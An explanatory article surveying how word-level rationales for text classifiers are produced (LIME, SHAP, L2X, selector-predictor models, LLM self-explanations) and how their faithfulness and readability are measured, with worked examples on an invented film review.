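# Faithfulness and readability of word-level explanations for text classifiers

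## What is a token-level rationale, and where does it come from?

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a text got its label. A common substitute is a token-level rationale, which is a subset of the input words shown to a person as the reason for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe why people want these highlighted words. A user may want to dispute a decision, a developer may be looking for the source of an error, and someone who does not know the right answer may use the highlighted words to judge how far to trust the label. All of these uses fail if the words had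 little to do with the classifier's computation, or if the person cannot make sense of them.

Suppose a classifier has to label this invented review as positive or negative: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I was never bored." Software first splits the review into tokens, the units in which a model takes in text, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token, the review has sixteen tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. The classifier turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and uses the sixteen vectors to compute a probability for each label. If it gives 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative, it predicts "positive", and a rationale for that prediction might consist of "superb", "never" and "bored". A keyword explanation is a rationale presented as a short list of words without the surrounding sentence.

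Rationales come from four sources. Three of them, attribution methods, trained explainers and the self-explanations of language models, explain an existing model. The fourth is the selector-predictor model, which uses the rationale to make its own predictions.

### Attribution methods and the top-k cut

An attribution method gives each input token an importance score for one prediction of a trained classifier. Gradient-based methods use the classifier's internals. The gradient for "superb" is the rate at which the positive probability changes as that word's embedding moves slightly, and the simplest score is the size of this gradient. A variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Both scores describe the classifier only near the actual input, and at 0.92 the probability may have levelled off, so that even a decisive word has a small gradient. Integrated gradients avoids this problem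 by adding up the gradients along a straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compares it with five other scoring methods.

Perturbation-based methods alter the text and run the classifier again, so they need no access to its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME. For the review, LIME makes many copies with random sets of words deleted, and the classifier gives each copy a probability. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts these probabilities from which words are present. The model has one coefficient per word, which is that word's score. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each copy's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight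 drops off. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains, so the two occurrences of "is" share one score.

Because the copies are random, two runs can yield different words. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) refers to documented instability across repeated runs and to LIME's lasting popularity despite it. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text. "Never bored" is a small example, since the effect of each word depends on the other.

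For sharing out credit among words that act together, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned to game theory. Their method, SHAP, assigns each token its Shapley value. Add the tokens to an empty text one at a time, note how much the probability changes when token i enters, and average over all possible orders. For M tokens,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

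where the sum runs over all sets S of tokens that do not contain i, and f(S) is the classifier's output when only the tokens in S are present.

For the fragment "never bored", a classifier might give a positive probability of 0.5 to an empty text, 0.5 to "never" alone, 0.2 to "bored" alone and 0.7 to both. If "never" enters first, it adds nothing and "bored" then adds 0.2. If "bored" enters first, it subtracts 0.3 and "never" then adds 0.5. SHAP averages each word's effect over the two orders, which gives +0.25 for "never" and −0.05 for "bored". These sum to 0.2, the phrase's total effect on the probability. A cruder test, deleting one word at a time from the full phrase, gives +0.5 for "never" and +0.2 for "bored". So "bored" counts against the positive label under SHAP and in favour of it under deletion. Both calculations are correct and use the same classifier, so the disagreement comes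 entirely from the explanation method.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods with additive scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the model's output, absent tokens score zero, and a token's score never falls when a change in the model leaves that token's contribution equal or larger. Sixteen tokens have 65,536 subsets, so the practical version, Kernel SHAP, runs the classifier on a sample of them. It then fits a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but its weights follow from the theory, while LIME's are a heuristic choice. SHAP represents a token's absence by averaging the model's output over what might have appeared in its place. Kernel SHAP approximates that average by treating the tokens as independent, although words in a sentence depend on one another.

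A rationale is usually made from token scores by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. Suppose "superb" scores 0.25, "never" 0.20, "acting" 0.06, "bored" −0.05 and the rest about zero. With k = 3, roughly a fifth of the review, the rationale is "superb", "never", "acting", which leaves out the word that "never" negates. The alternative is to keep the unbroken span of k tokens with the highest total score, here "acting is superb". The classifier does not determine k. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) set it to the average length of human-marked rationales where a dataset had them, rounded to the nearest tenth of the text, and to 20% elsewhere. Chrysostomou and Aletras consider such choices ad hoc. For each text, they propose choosing the scoring method, the length, and whether to keep the top tokens or a span, based on which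 resulting rationale changes the classifier's output most when masked.

### Selector-predictor models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the cut into the model. A selector (they call it the generator) marks each token of the input with a 1 or a 0. A predictor (their encoder) receives only the tokens marked 1 and outputs the label. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training adjusts both modules together to lower one cost:

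cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ ‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, z the string of ones and zeros, y the correct output and enc(z, x) the predictor's output from the selected tokens. The squared error penalises inaccurate predictions, the λ₁ term penalises each selected token, and the λ₂ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected tokens, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the review, selecting "superb", "never" and "bored" gives three tokens and four switches, while selecting "The acting is superb" gives four tokens and two switches. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and both selections predict the label equally well, the phrase has the lower loss.

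Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be interpretable and sufficient for the prediction, and they assume that a short selection is interpretable. Their training objective therefore uses length and contiguity as proxies for how well a person understands the selected words. Later work kept this approach but changed the terms in the objective. For example, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a length term that keeps the share of selected tokens close to a preset level.

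Their main test used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the selected words were in sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance. A baseline that used attention weights (the numbers by which a network mixes information from different tokens) scored 80.6%. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with people. Training is also awkward. A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the method samples selections and learns from their average loss. Jain and colleagues found the outcome sensitive to the random seed and the λ settings. Joint training can also lead to degeneration, in which the two modules use uninformative tokens as a code for the label.

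A selector-predictor model provides rationales only for its own predictions, so it cannot explain another classifier that is already in use.

### Trained explainers and self-explanations

A trained explainer applies the idea of a learned selector to an existing classifier. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces an explainer called L2X. It is trained to select the k words that have the highest mutual information with the classifier's output, meaning the words that, once known, most reduce uncertainty about what the classifier will predict. The training target is the classifier's own probabilities, not the correct labels. Mutual information can't be computed directly for a large model, so a helper network learns to predict the classifier's output from the selected words. The average log-probability that the helper gives to that output is, up to a constant, a lower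 bound on the mutual information, and training raises it by adjusting the explainer and helper together. A smooth approximation to sampling k words lets gradients flow through the selection.

Once trained, L2X explains a review in a single pass, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need to run the classifier thousands of times. Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words (k = 10) from each of a set of film reviews averaging 231 words. When they gave the original classifier only those ten words, with blanks for the rest, it made the same prediction as on the full text for over 90% of the reviews. This does not establish that the selected words contributed to the full-text prediction, because a word can be informative about an output without having contributed to it.

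If the classifier is a large language model, a user can ask it which words mattered. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) defines self-explanations as free-text explanations from the same model that makes the prediction. The word-level version limits the answer to words from the input. Asked about the review, a model might name "superb". Although the same model produces the label and the explanation, the explanation is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure makes it depend on the computation behind the label. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which restricts explanations to one word, assumes that no ground truth exists for a faithful self-explanation. Its training examples, called "pseudo-faithful", use the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. A model trained on them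 presumably learns that method's biases too.

### Faithful, plausible, readable

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what the model used for its prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it agrees with what people would mark or find convincing. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) describes plausibility as a majority of readers agreeing that the explanation accounts for the prediction. Readability is how easily a person can understand the rationale and infer the predicted label from it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflate these properties, and the review shows how much they can differ.

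Suppose the word "acting" appeared almost only in positive reviews in the training data, and that this word alone accounts for most of the 0.92. The rationale "acting" is then faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The explanation looked absurd but matched the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

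For the same imaginary classifier, the rationale "superb" is plausible and easy to read but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one when the stakes are high, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct predictions, even though no explanation would have anything to do with how the classifier made its prediction.

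Readability can fail even when a rationale is faithful to the classifier and matches the words people would choose. Suppose a classifier depends on "superb", "never" and "bored" in a film review, and most people would underline the same words. They read well when underlined in the review, but as a keyword list in another order, "never, superb, bored", they suggest that the reviewer hated the film.

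All three are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree. Researchers usually measure it by removing the rationale (comprehensiveness) or keeping only the rationale (sufficiency) and recording how far the predicted class's probability falls.

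### What "faithful by construction" covers

Jain and colleagues instead tried to make faithfulness follow from the design. Their method, FRESH, trains three modules one after another. A support model learns the task on full texts and is used only to score the tokens, by attention weights or gradients. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale with one of the two cuts above. A final classifier then trains and predicts on the extracted words alone. This avoids the unstable joint training of selector and predictor, and the loss of accuracy can be small. On long film reviews, with 30% of the text, the final classifier reached a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that weighs all labels equally) of 0.94, against 0.95 for a model with the full text. But the loss was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where the best variant scored 0.81 with 20% of the text, against 0.90 with all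 of it.

If the final classifier receives only "superb", "never" and "acting", no other word can enter its computation, so the rationale is faithful to that classifier. This holds even if the support model's scores poorly reflect how that model makes its predictions, so FRESH can use scoring methods that nobody trusts as explanations. But the rationale does not explain the support model, or any other classifier trained on full texts. The word "thin", which the final classifier does not receive, may still affect the result, because the support model processes it while scoring the other words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a given rationale or how the final classifier uses it.

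*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can be faithful in the sense of FRESH while its rationales explain nothing. In the paper's example, an ordinary opaque classifier first processes the whole text. A selector then passes the first word to a predictor if the classifier's label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. For the review, the rationale would be "The" in one case and "The plot" in the other. The predictor can learn this code perfectly, and it receives only the rationale, so the model counts as faithful. The paper also gives a less obvious version, in which the selector passes on the most positive words after a positive label and the most negative words after a negative one. A reader would see "superb" in the first case and "thin" and "bored" in the second, and would find either convincing, although the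 opaque classifier had chosen the label before the selector chose any words.

Such a leak is possible in FRESH because its support model is itself a complete classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for one by trying to predict the models' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For FRESH, their accuracy was 35% on news items with four topics, where chance is 25%, and 54% on long film reviews, where chance is 50%. These figures are modest, and lower than those for the model of Lei and colleagues on the same data (41% and 69%). The results show that the architecture does not prevent the predictor from using this signal but, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they do not prove that it does.

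Inspecting the selector's behaviour from outside has not helped much so far. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 23% of cases for a model like Lei and colleagues', and in 34% for a more accurate variant with a softer selection step. They then showed ten real decisions to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

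## How is the faithfulness of a rationale measured?

Researchers have no ground truth for the reasons behind a neural network's prediction, so they rely on two tests. Comprehensiveness removes the rationale from the text, and sufficiency keeps only the rationale. The standard formulas for both come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. The datasets include film reviews, reports of clinical trials and questions about Wikipedia passages.

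### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the text, r the rationale and x \ r the text without the rationale. Let j be the class that the classifier m predicts for the full text, and m(x)ⱼ the probability it gives to that class. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

The classifier gave the full review a positive probability of 0.92. Without the three words, the review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is and I was." Suppose the classifier gives this text 0.40 and the three words alone 0.88. Comprehensiveness is then 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so this rationale does well on both.

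A rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. If "superb" alone scored 0.90, it would have an excellent sufficiency of 0.02. But the classifier might still give 0.85 to the review without "superb", because "never bored" supports the same prediction, and comprehensiveness would be only 0.07. Either metric can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident in its prediction after the words that were supposed to explain it were removed.

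Longer rationales have an easy advantage, since a rationale that contains the whole text has a sufficiency of exactly zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length when they compare attribution methods. One option is to use the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, but *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that scores from different datasets are then not comparable. The other option is to average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

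average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [ m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ ], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| = 5 is the number of lengths, and rₖ contains the tokens up to the k-th length. In a review of 200 tokens, the five rationales have 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens. If removing them lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60, the sum is 1.42 and the average is 0.24. The divisor is six because the sum includes k = 0, where no tokens are removed and the probability doesn't fall. For sufficiency, the k = 0 term, read literally, is the fall in probability when the whole text is removed. *A Multilingual Perspective* describes a plain average over the five lengths, which would give 0.28 in this example. The choice of average changes the published numbers but not the ranking of methods on one classifier.

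DeYoung and colleagues reported these averages for several scoring methods. The results below are for film reviews, with a classifier built on the pretrained language model BERT. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the tokens people marked get the highest scores.

| Token scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
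| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness metrics, although attention weights agreed much better with people. It is important to compare these results with random scores. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention was worse than keeping words at random, with a sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487 (lower is better).

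### Which direction is better?

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score falls as a rationale becomes more sufficient. Descriptions of the score also vary. *ERASER*, a summary on the website of Salesforce, which employed some of the benchmark's creators, calls sufficiency the extent to which the model "actually used" the rationale. The formula doesn't measure this, because a rationale can be enough for a prediction without having led to it, as with the ten words that L2X selects.

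Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed the scale:

Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

Comp(r) = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale))

Here p is the probability of the predicted class, and higher is better for both. The rationale in the example has a sufficiency of 0.04 under ERASER's formula and 0.96 under this one. The maximum also sets negative differences to zero, but Carton and colleagues found that this makes little practical difference. Readers comparing sufficiency figures from two papers have to check which formula each paper uses.

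### The score of an empty text

Suppose the classifier favours the positive label so strongly that an empty text scores 0.85. An empty rationale then has an ERASER sufficiency of 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. This looks almost perfect and is barely worse than the 0.04 of "superb, never, bored".

Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one. Here it is 0.07. They then compute

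normalised sufficiency = [ Suff(r) − Suff(empty) ] / [ 1 − Suff(empty) ]

normalised comprehensiveness = Comp(r) / Comp(whole text)

and clip both to the range from 0 to 1. On their reversed scale, the three words have a sufficiency of 0.96 and the empty rationale has 0.93, so normalised sufficiency is 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43. In other words, the three words recover 43% of the distance between the empty text and the full one, and the empty rationale recovers none of it. If the empty text had scored 0.50, the same three words would have recovered 0.38 of 0.42, or about 90%.

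Normalised comprehensiveness works less well for this classifier. Dividing the raw value of 0.52 by 0.07 gives 7.4, which is clipped to 1. The raw value is large because the remaining text still contains "thin", which pushes the probability far below that of an empty text. A rationale whose removal lowered the probability by only 0.07 would also score 1, so the normalised metric does not distinguish the two. Carton and colleagues found a related problem with a simple logistic regression model on short film-review snippets. Its probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7, which made the null differences small and the normalised scores suspiciously high.

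### How human rationales score

Many evaluations assume that human rationales are the gold standard. If so, they should do well on these metrics. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets. Three are ordinary classification tasks: personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (WikiAttack), and sentiment in film-review snippets (SST) and full film reviews (Movie). The other three concern the relation between two texts: answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), and pairs of sentences that may agree or conflict (E-SNLI). The SST rationales are less direct than the others because Carton and colleagues derived them from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

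Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the most accurate of the four classifiers trained, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of the six datasets. The same rationale can therefore score worse with a better classifier, so raw scores can't be compared across classifiers.

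Two low scores had different causes, but both point to a real gap in the human rationale. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the rationale omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005 on the reversed scale. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, annotators missed a second personal attack, which was enough to keep the prediction the same after the marked words were removed, so comprehensiveness was only 0.001.

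Carton and colleagues blame the metrics or the classifier for two other cases. One E-SNLI pair describes a man who "sits" on a couch and then a man who is "laying" on it. A person needs only these two words to spot the contradiction, but the rationale had a sufficiency of 0.002 and a comprehensiveness of 0.999. Carton and colleagues conclude that the classifier had not learned the expected rule. However, removing the words destroyed the prediction, so the classifier may have used them, but only together with their context. The other case is a harmless comment, "makes sense. have a good one", whose correct human rationale is empty because there is no attack to mark. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the classifier's default answer was "no attack".

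Normalisation removed some of these distortions. Sufficiency for harmless WikiAttack comments dropped sharply, and on FEVER a gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims mostly disappeared. Similar gaps on Movie and MultiRC remained, so the classifier's default answer does not explain them. When Carton and colleagues measured RoBERTa after each pass through the training data, they also found that the normalised scores kept changing even though accuracy settled after the first pass. Most of these changes were modest, but they could decide a close comparison between two explanation methods.

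A fall in probability is also weak evidence of whether the classifier still gets the answer right. RoBERTa had a sufficiency of 0.85 on MultiRC and almost the same on SST, but when it received only the human rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. Carton and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, which improved its accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets. So some of the apparent insufficiency arose because the classifier had not been trained on shortened texts.

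More recent evidence also suggests that agreement with human rationales is a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared human rationales with attributions from three language models, using about 400 E-SNLI examples per model. They detected no correlation between overlap with the human rationales and their own faithfulness score, though the samples were too small to rule out a weak one, below roughly 0.14.

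### Fidelity curves

One pair of scores cannot show whether a rationale contains useless words. Carton and colleagues therefore remove random tokens from the rationale, in steps of 5% until none remain, and recompute normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each step to produce two "fidelity curves". The two curves carry different information because each removed token rejoins the rest of the text.

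If "superb" alone supports the positive label, comprehensiveness falls quickly once "superb" is back in the remaining text. If "never" and "bored" work only as a pair, returning one of them does little, and comprehensiveness falls slowly. Sufficiency, on the other hand, falls slowly when the lost tokens were useless or had substitutes in the rationale. Carton and colleagues interpret the combinations, with higher being better on both scales, as follows:

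| Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Interpretation | Datasets with this pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls slowly | Falls fast | Redundant tokens | Movie, WikiAttack, SST |
| Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Irrelevant tokens | None |
| Falls fast | Falls slowly | Tokens that depend on each other | E-SNLI, mostly MultiRC |
| Falls fast | Falls fast | Brief, with little waste | FEVER |

Carton and colleagues discuss the FEVER result in terms of irrelevance, but this contradicts their own scheme, in which two fast falls indicate brevity. The MultiRC result fits the dataset's design, since each question requires several sentences. Redundancy is also unsurprising in full film reviews, which usually give many reasons for one opinion. Six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge.

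### Texts with missing words

All these scores depend on how the classifier handles texts with words removed, such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is and I was." Nobody writes film reviews like this, so the training data contained none. The usual objection is that the probability may fall because the text is strange rather than because important words are missing.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this version of the objection is too weak. For a single trained classifier, the paper argues, removing the words clearly caused the fall, but the size of the fall can depend largely on the classifier's random starting weights and training settings. Hase, Xie and Bansal imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for "superb",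 a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token and measures the change in output. The training data never contained the mask token, so the starting weights and training settings largely determine the output for it, and the measured importance of "superb" therefore depends on them too.

People expect a rationale to reflect what the classifier learned from data. Hase and colleagues call a rationale that partly reflects the random seed "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, and they apply the same argument to the metrics. Two classifiers that behave the same way on real reviews could give the same rationale different scores, even though each measured fall would be accurate.

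### Other ways of removing a token

One response is to remove words less disruptively. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: deleting the tokens, as ERASER does; replacing them with the mask token; setting their embeddings to zero; blocking the network's attention to them; and averaging the prediction over plausible substitutes from a language model. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Each method removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the classifier.

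Of the ways to remove words, mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on SST-2, a two-label version of SST, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. With BERT on the same data, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

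Basu and Chakraborty tested another option, "retrieval infill", on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It keeps the text the same length by replacing each token outside the rationale with a token from another example in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that indicate a label. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. With "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale, deleting everything else leaves a probability of 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the difference. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and preserves 39%.

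Basu and Chakraborty then calculated a win rate, which is how often the rationale beat random sets of tokens of the same size. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, so a method that seemed faithful under deletion did worse than chance under infill. On long film reviews, the same model had a higher win rate with infill (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts, and only 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset crossed their threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible because infill is also flawed. The borrowed words can still carry hints about the label, even after filtering, and the resulting word strings are ones that no one would write.

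### Training on texts with gaps

A second reply is to make such texts familiar to the classifier. ROAR, an early approach from image recognition, removes the supposedly important parts from all the training data and trains a new model. If the new model does badly, the removed parts carried information. But according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), work on a later method, ROAD, showed that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining takes a lot of computation and measures a new model instead of the one that needs explaining.

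Hase and colleagues train the classifier only once, but add to each batch a second copy of each of its texts, with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. The differences between the ways of removing a token almost disappeared.

The faithfulness scores changed a great deal as well. As one of their methods, Hase and colleagues tried random rationales and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of these rationales fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points (hundredths of probability) after the new training. They explain that strange texts more easily push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1, which makes extreme scores easy to find. (They correctly state that lower sufficiency is better, but their formal objective asks for the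 maximum, which would select the worst rationale. The results follow the correct direction.)

The ranking of methods can change too. In their results on SNLI, the set of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, LIME is compared with Anchors, a method that looks for words that almost guarantee the prediction. With ordinary training, Anchors had a better (lower) sufficiency than LIME, 11.9 against 20.0. With the new training, LIME was better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. The reversal shows that a ranking from one classifier may not carry over to another. It doesn't prove that the first ranking was wrong, because the two classifiers may well work differently.

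Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to every amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. The wider range matters for comprehensiveness, which usually removes only a small part of the text, because Hase and colleagues' altered copies always lack at least half of it. Madsen and colleagues also test whether the masked texts are still unusual for the classifier, by comparing its internal activations with those for randomly masked validation texts. The masked texts may still be unusual even if this test detects no difference.

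One way to measure faithfulness is to mask the highest-scoring tokens in steps and recompute the scores after each step, because a redundant word may become important once its substitute is gone. An explanation method counts as faithful only if this masking lowers the classifier's performance more than random masking does. In tests on 16 datasets, methods that themselves mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. This may be partly because the masking methods no longer had to rely on how the classifier reacted to unfamiliar texts.

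All of this requires control over training, which someone auditing a finished classifier doesn't have. F-Fidelity, a method from 2025, tries to get around this by fine-tuning the existing model on altered texts. Basu and Chakraborty object that this measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle such texts, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use. The auditor can therefore either test the model in use on texts unlike those it was trained on, or test a fine-tuned version that is familiar with altered texts. The developer can avoid this choice only by training the classifier with masking from the start and then putting that same classifier into use.

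### Soft masking

A third reply is to avoid removing whole tokens. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, depending on the token's importance score a, which lies between 0 and 1. Each number is kept with probability a for soft sufficiency and 1 − a for soft comprehensiveness. A token with a score of 0.25 therefore keeps about a quarter of its embedding in the first case and loses about a quarter in the second. The classifier's probabilities on these altered inputs then go into Carton and colleagues' normalised formulas. These metrics don't require choosing a rationale length, and they distinguish between methods that pick the same words but give them different scores.

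Zhao and Aletras judged the metrics by how often a real attribution method scored better on them than random scores did. This happened in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness, against 39.4% with the ordinary version, and in 46.2% with soft sufficiency, against 34.9%. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would give 50% if there were no ties. The comparison also doesn't establish that half-erased embeddings are closer to the training data than inputs with missing words are.

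Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more specific fault: soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness can favour a method just because its scores are higher. Suppose method A gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and method B gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the tokens identically. But in the version of soft sufficiency that Huang and Chan analyse, which keeps or drops whole embeddings, A keeps 2 tokens on average and B only 1.32, so A is likely to score better just because it keeps more of the text. Soft comprehensiveness also favours A, because higher scores remove more of the text.

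Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that its average score equals a common target π. With π = 0.33, method A gets α = 2 and its scores become identical to method B's, as they should. Repeating this for many values of π gives a curve for each method. In tests with Llama and Mistral language models, no attribution method was consistently best on corrected sufficiency, while Huang and Chan's new method did well on corrected comprehensiveness.

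The correction matters for earlier results such as those in *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for language models and adds soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness into one faithfulness score. A method with high average attribution scores can gain on both measures, so adding them doesn't cancel the bias. Unless the methods being compared have similar average attribution scores, part of any difference in their faithfulness scores may come from how much text each one keeps or removes.

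## How is readability measured, and can people use keyword explanations?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how a classifier's output changes when words are missing, not whether a person can make sense of the rationale. Researchers measure that in three ways. They show people the rationale without the rest of the text and count how often they infer the right label, ask people to rate how easy the rationale is to read, or compute a substitute from the words themselves, such as the share of stop words (very common words like "the" and "of"). The results can differ a lot. For example, most people would infer "positive" from "superb, never, acting" but find the list awkward, while a fluent passage about the plot may not indicate the label.

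### Guessing the label from ten keywords

Chen and colleagues tested L2X, their trained explainer, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For each film review, several workers saw the ten words that L2X had selected and inferred whether the review was positive or negative. Across 500 reviews, excluding those that came out as neutral, the workers' combined answer matched the classifier's prediction 84.4% of the time.

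Chen and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 83.3% that people achieve with the full reviews, but that figure comes from another paper, so a difference of one point means little. The test was also slightly easier than reading a pure keyword list, because when L2X selected neighbouring words, such as "not good at all", the workers saw them side by side.

In a second test, L2X selected one whole sentence per review, and people agreed with the classifier only 77.4% of the time. The average sentence in these reviews has about 22 words, so people did better with ten separate words than with a grammatical sentence about twice as long. The comparison is rough because the sentences explained a different classifier, but people don't seem to need grammar to recognise the sentiment of a film review.

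Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared L2X and LIME with their own trained explainer, AIM, in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*. LIME fits a new linear model for every text, while AIM trains two networks. The first outputs the coefficients of such a linear model for any text, with a separate set for each label. The second learns which words to keep in the altered copies of texts used for training.

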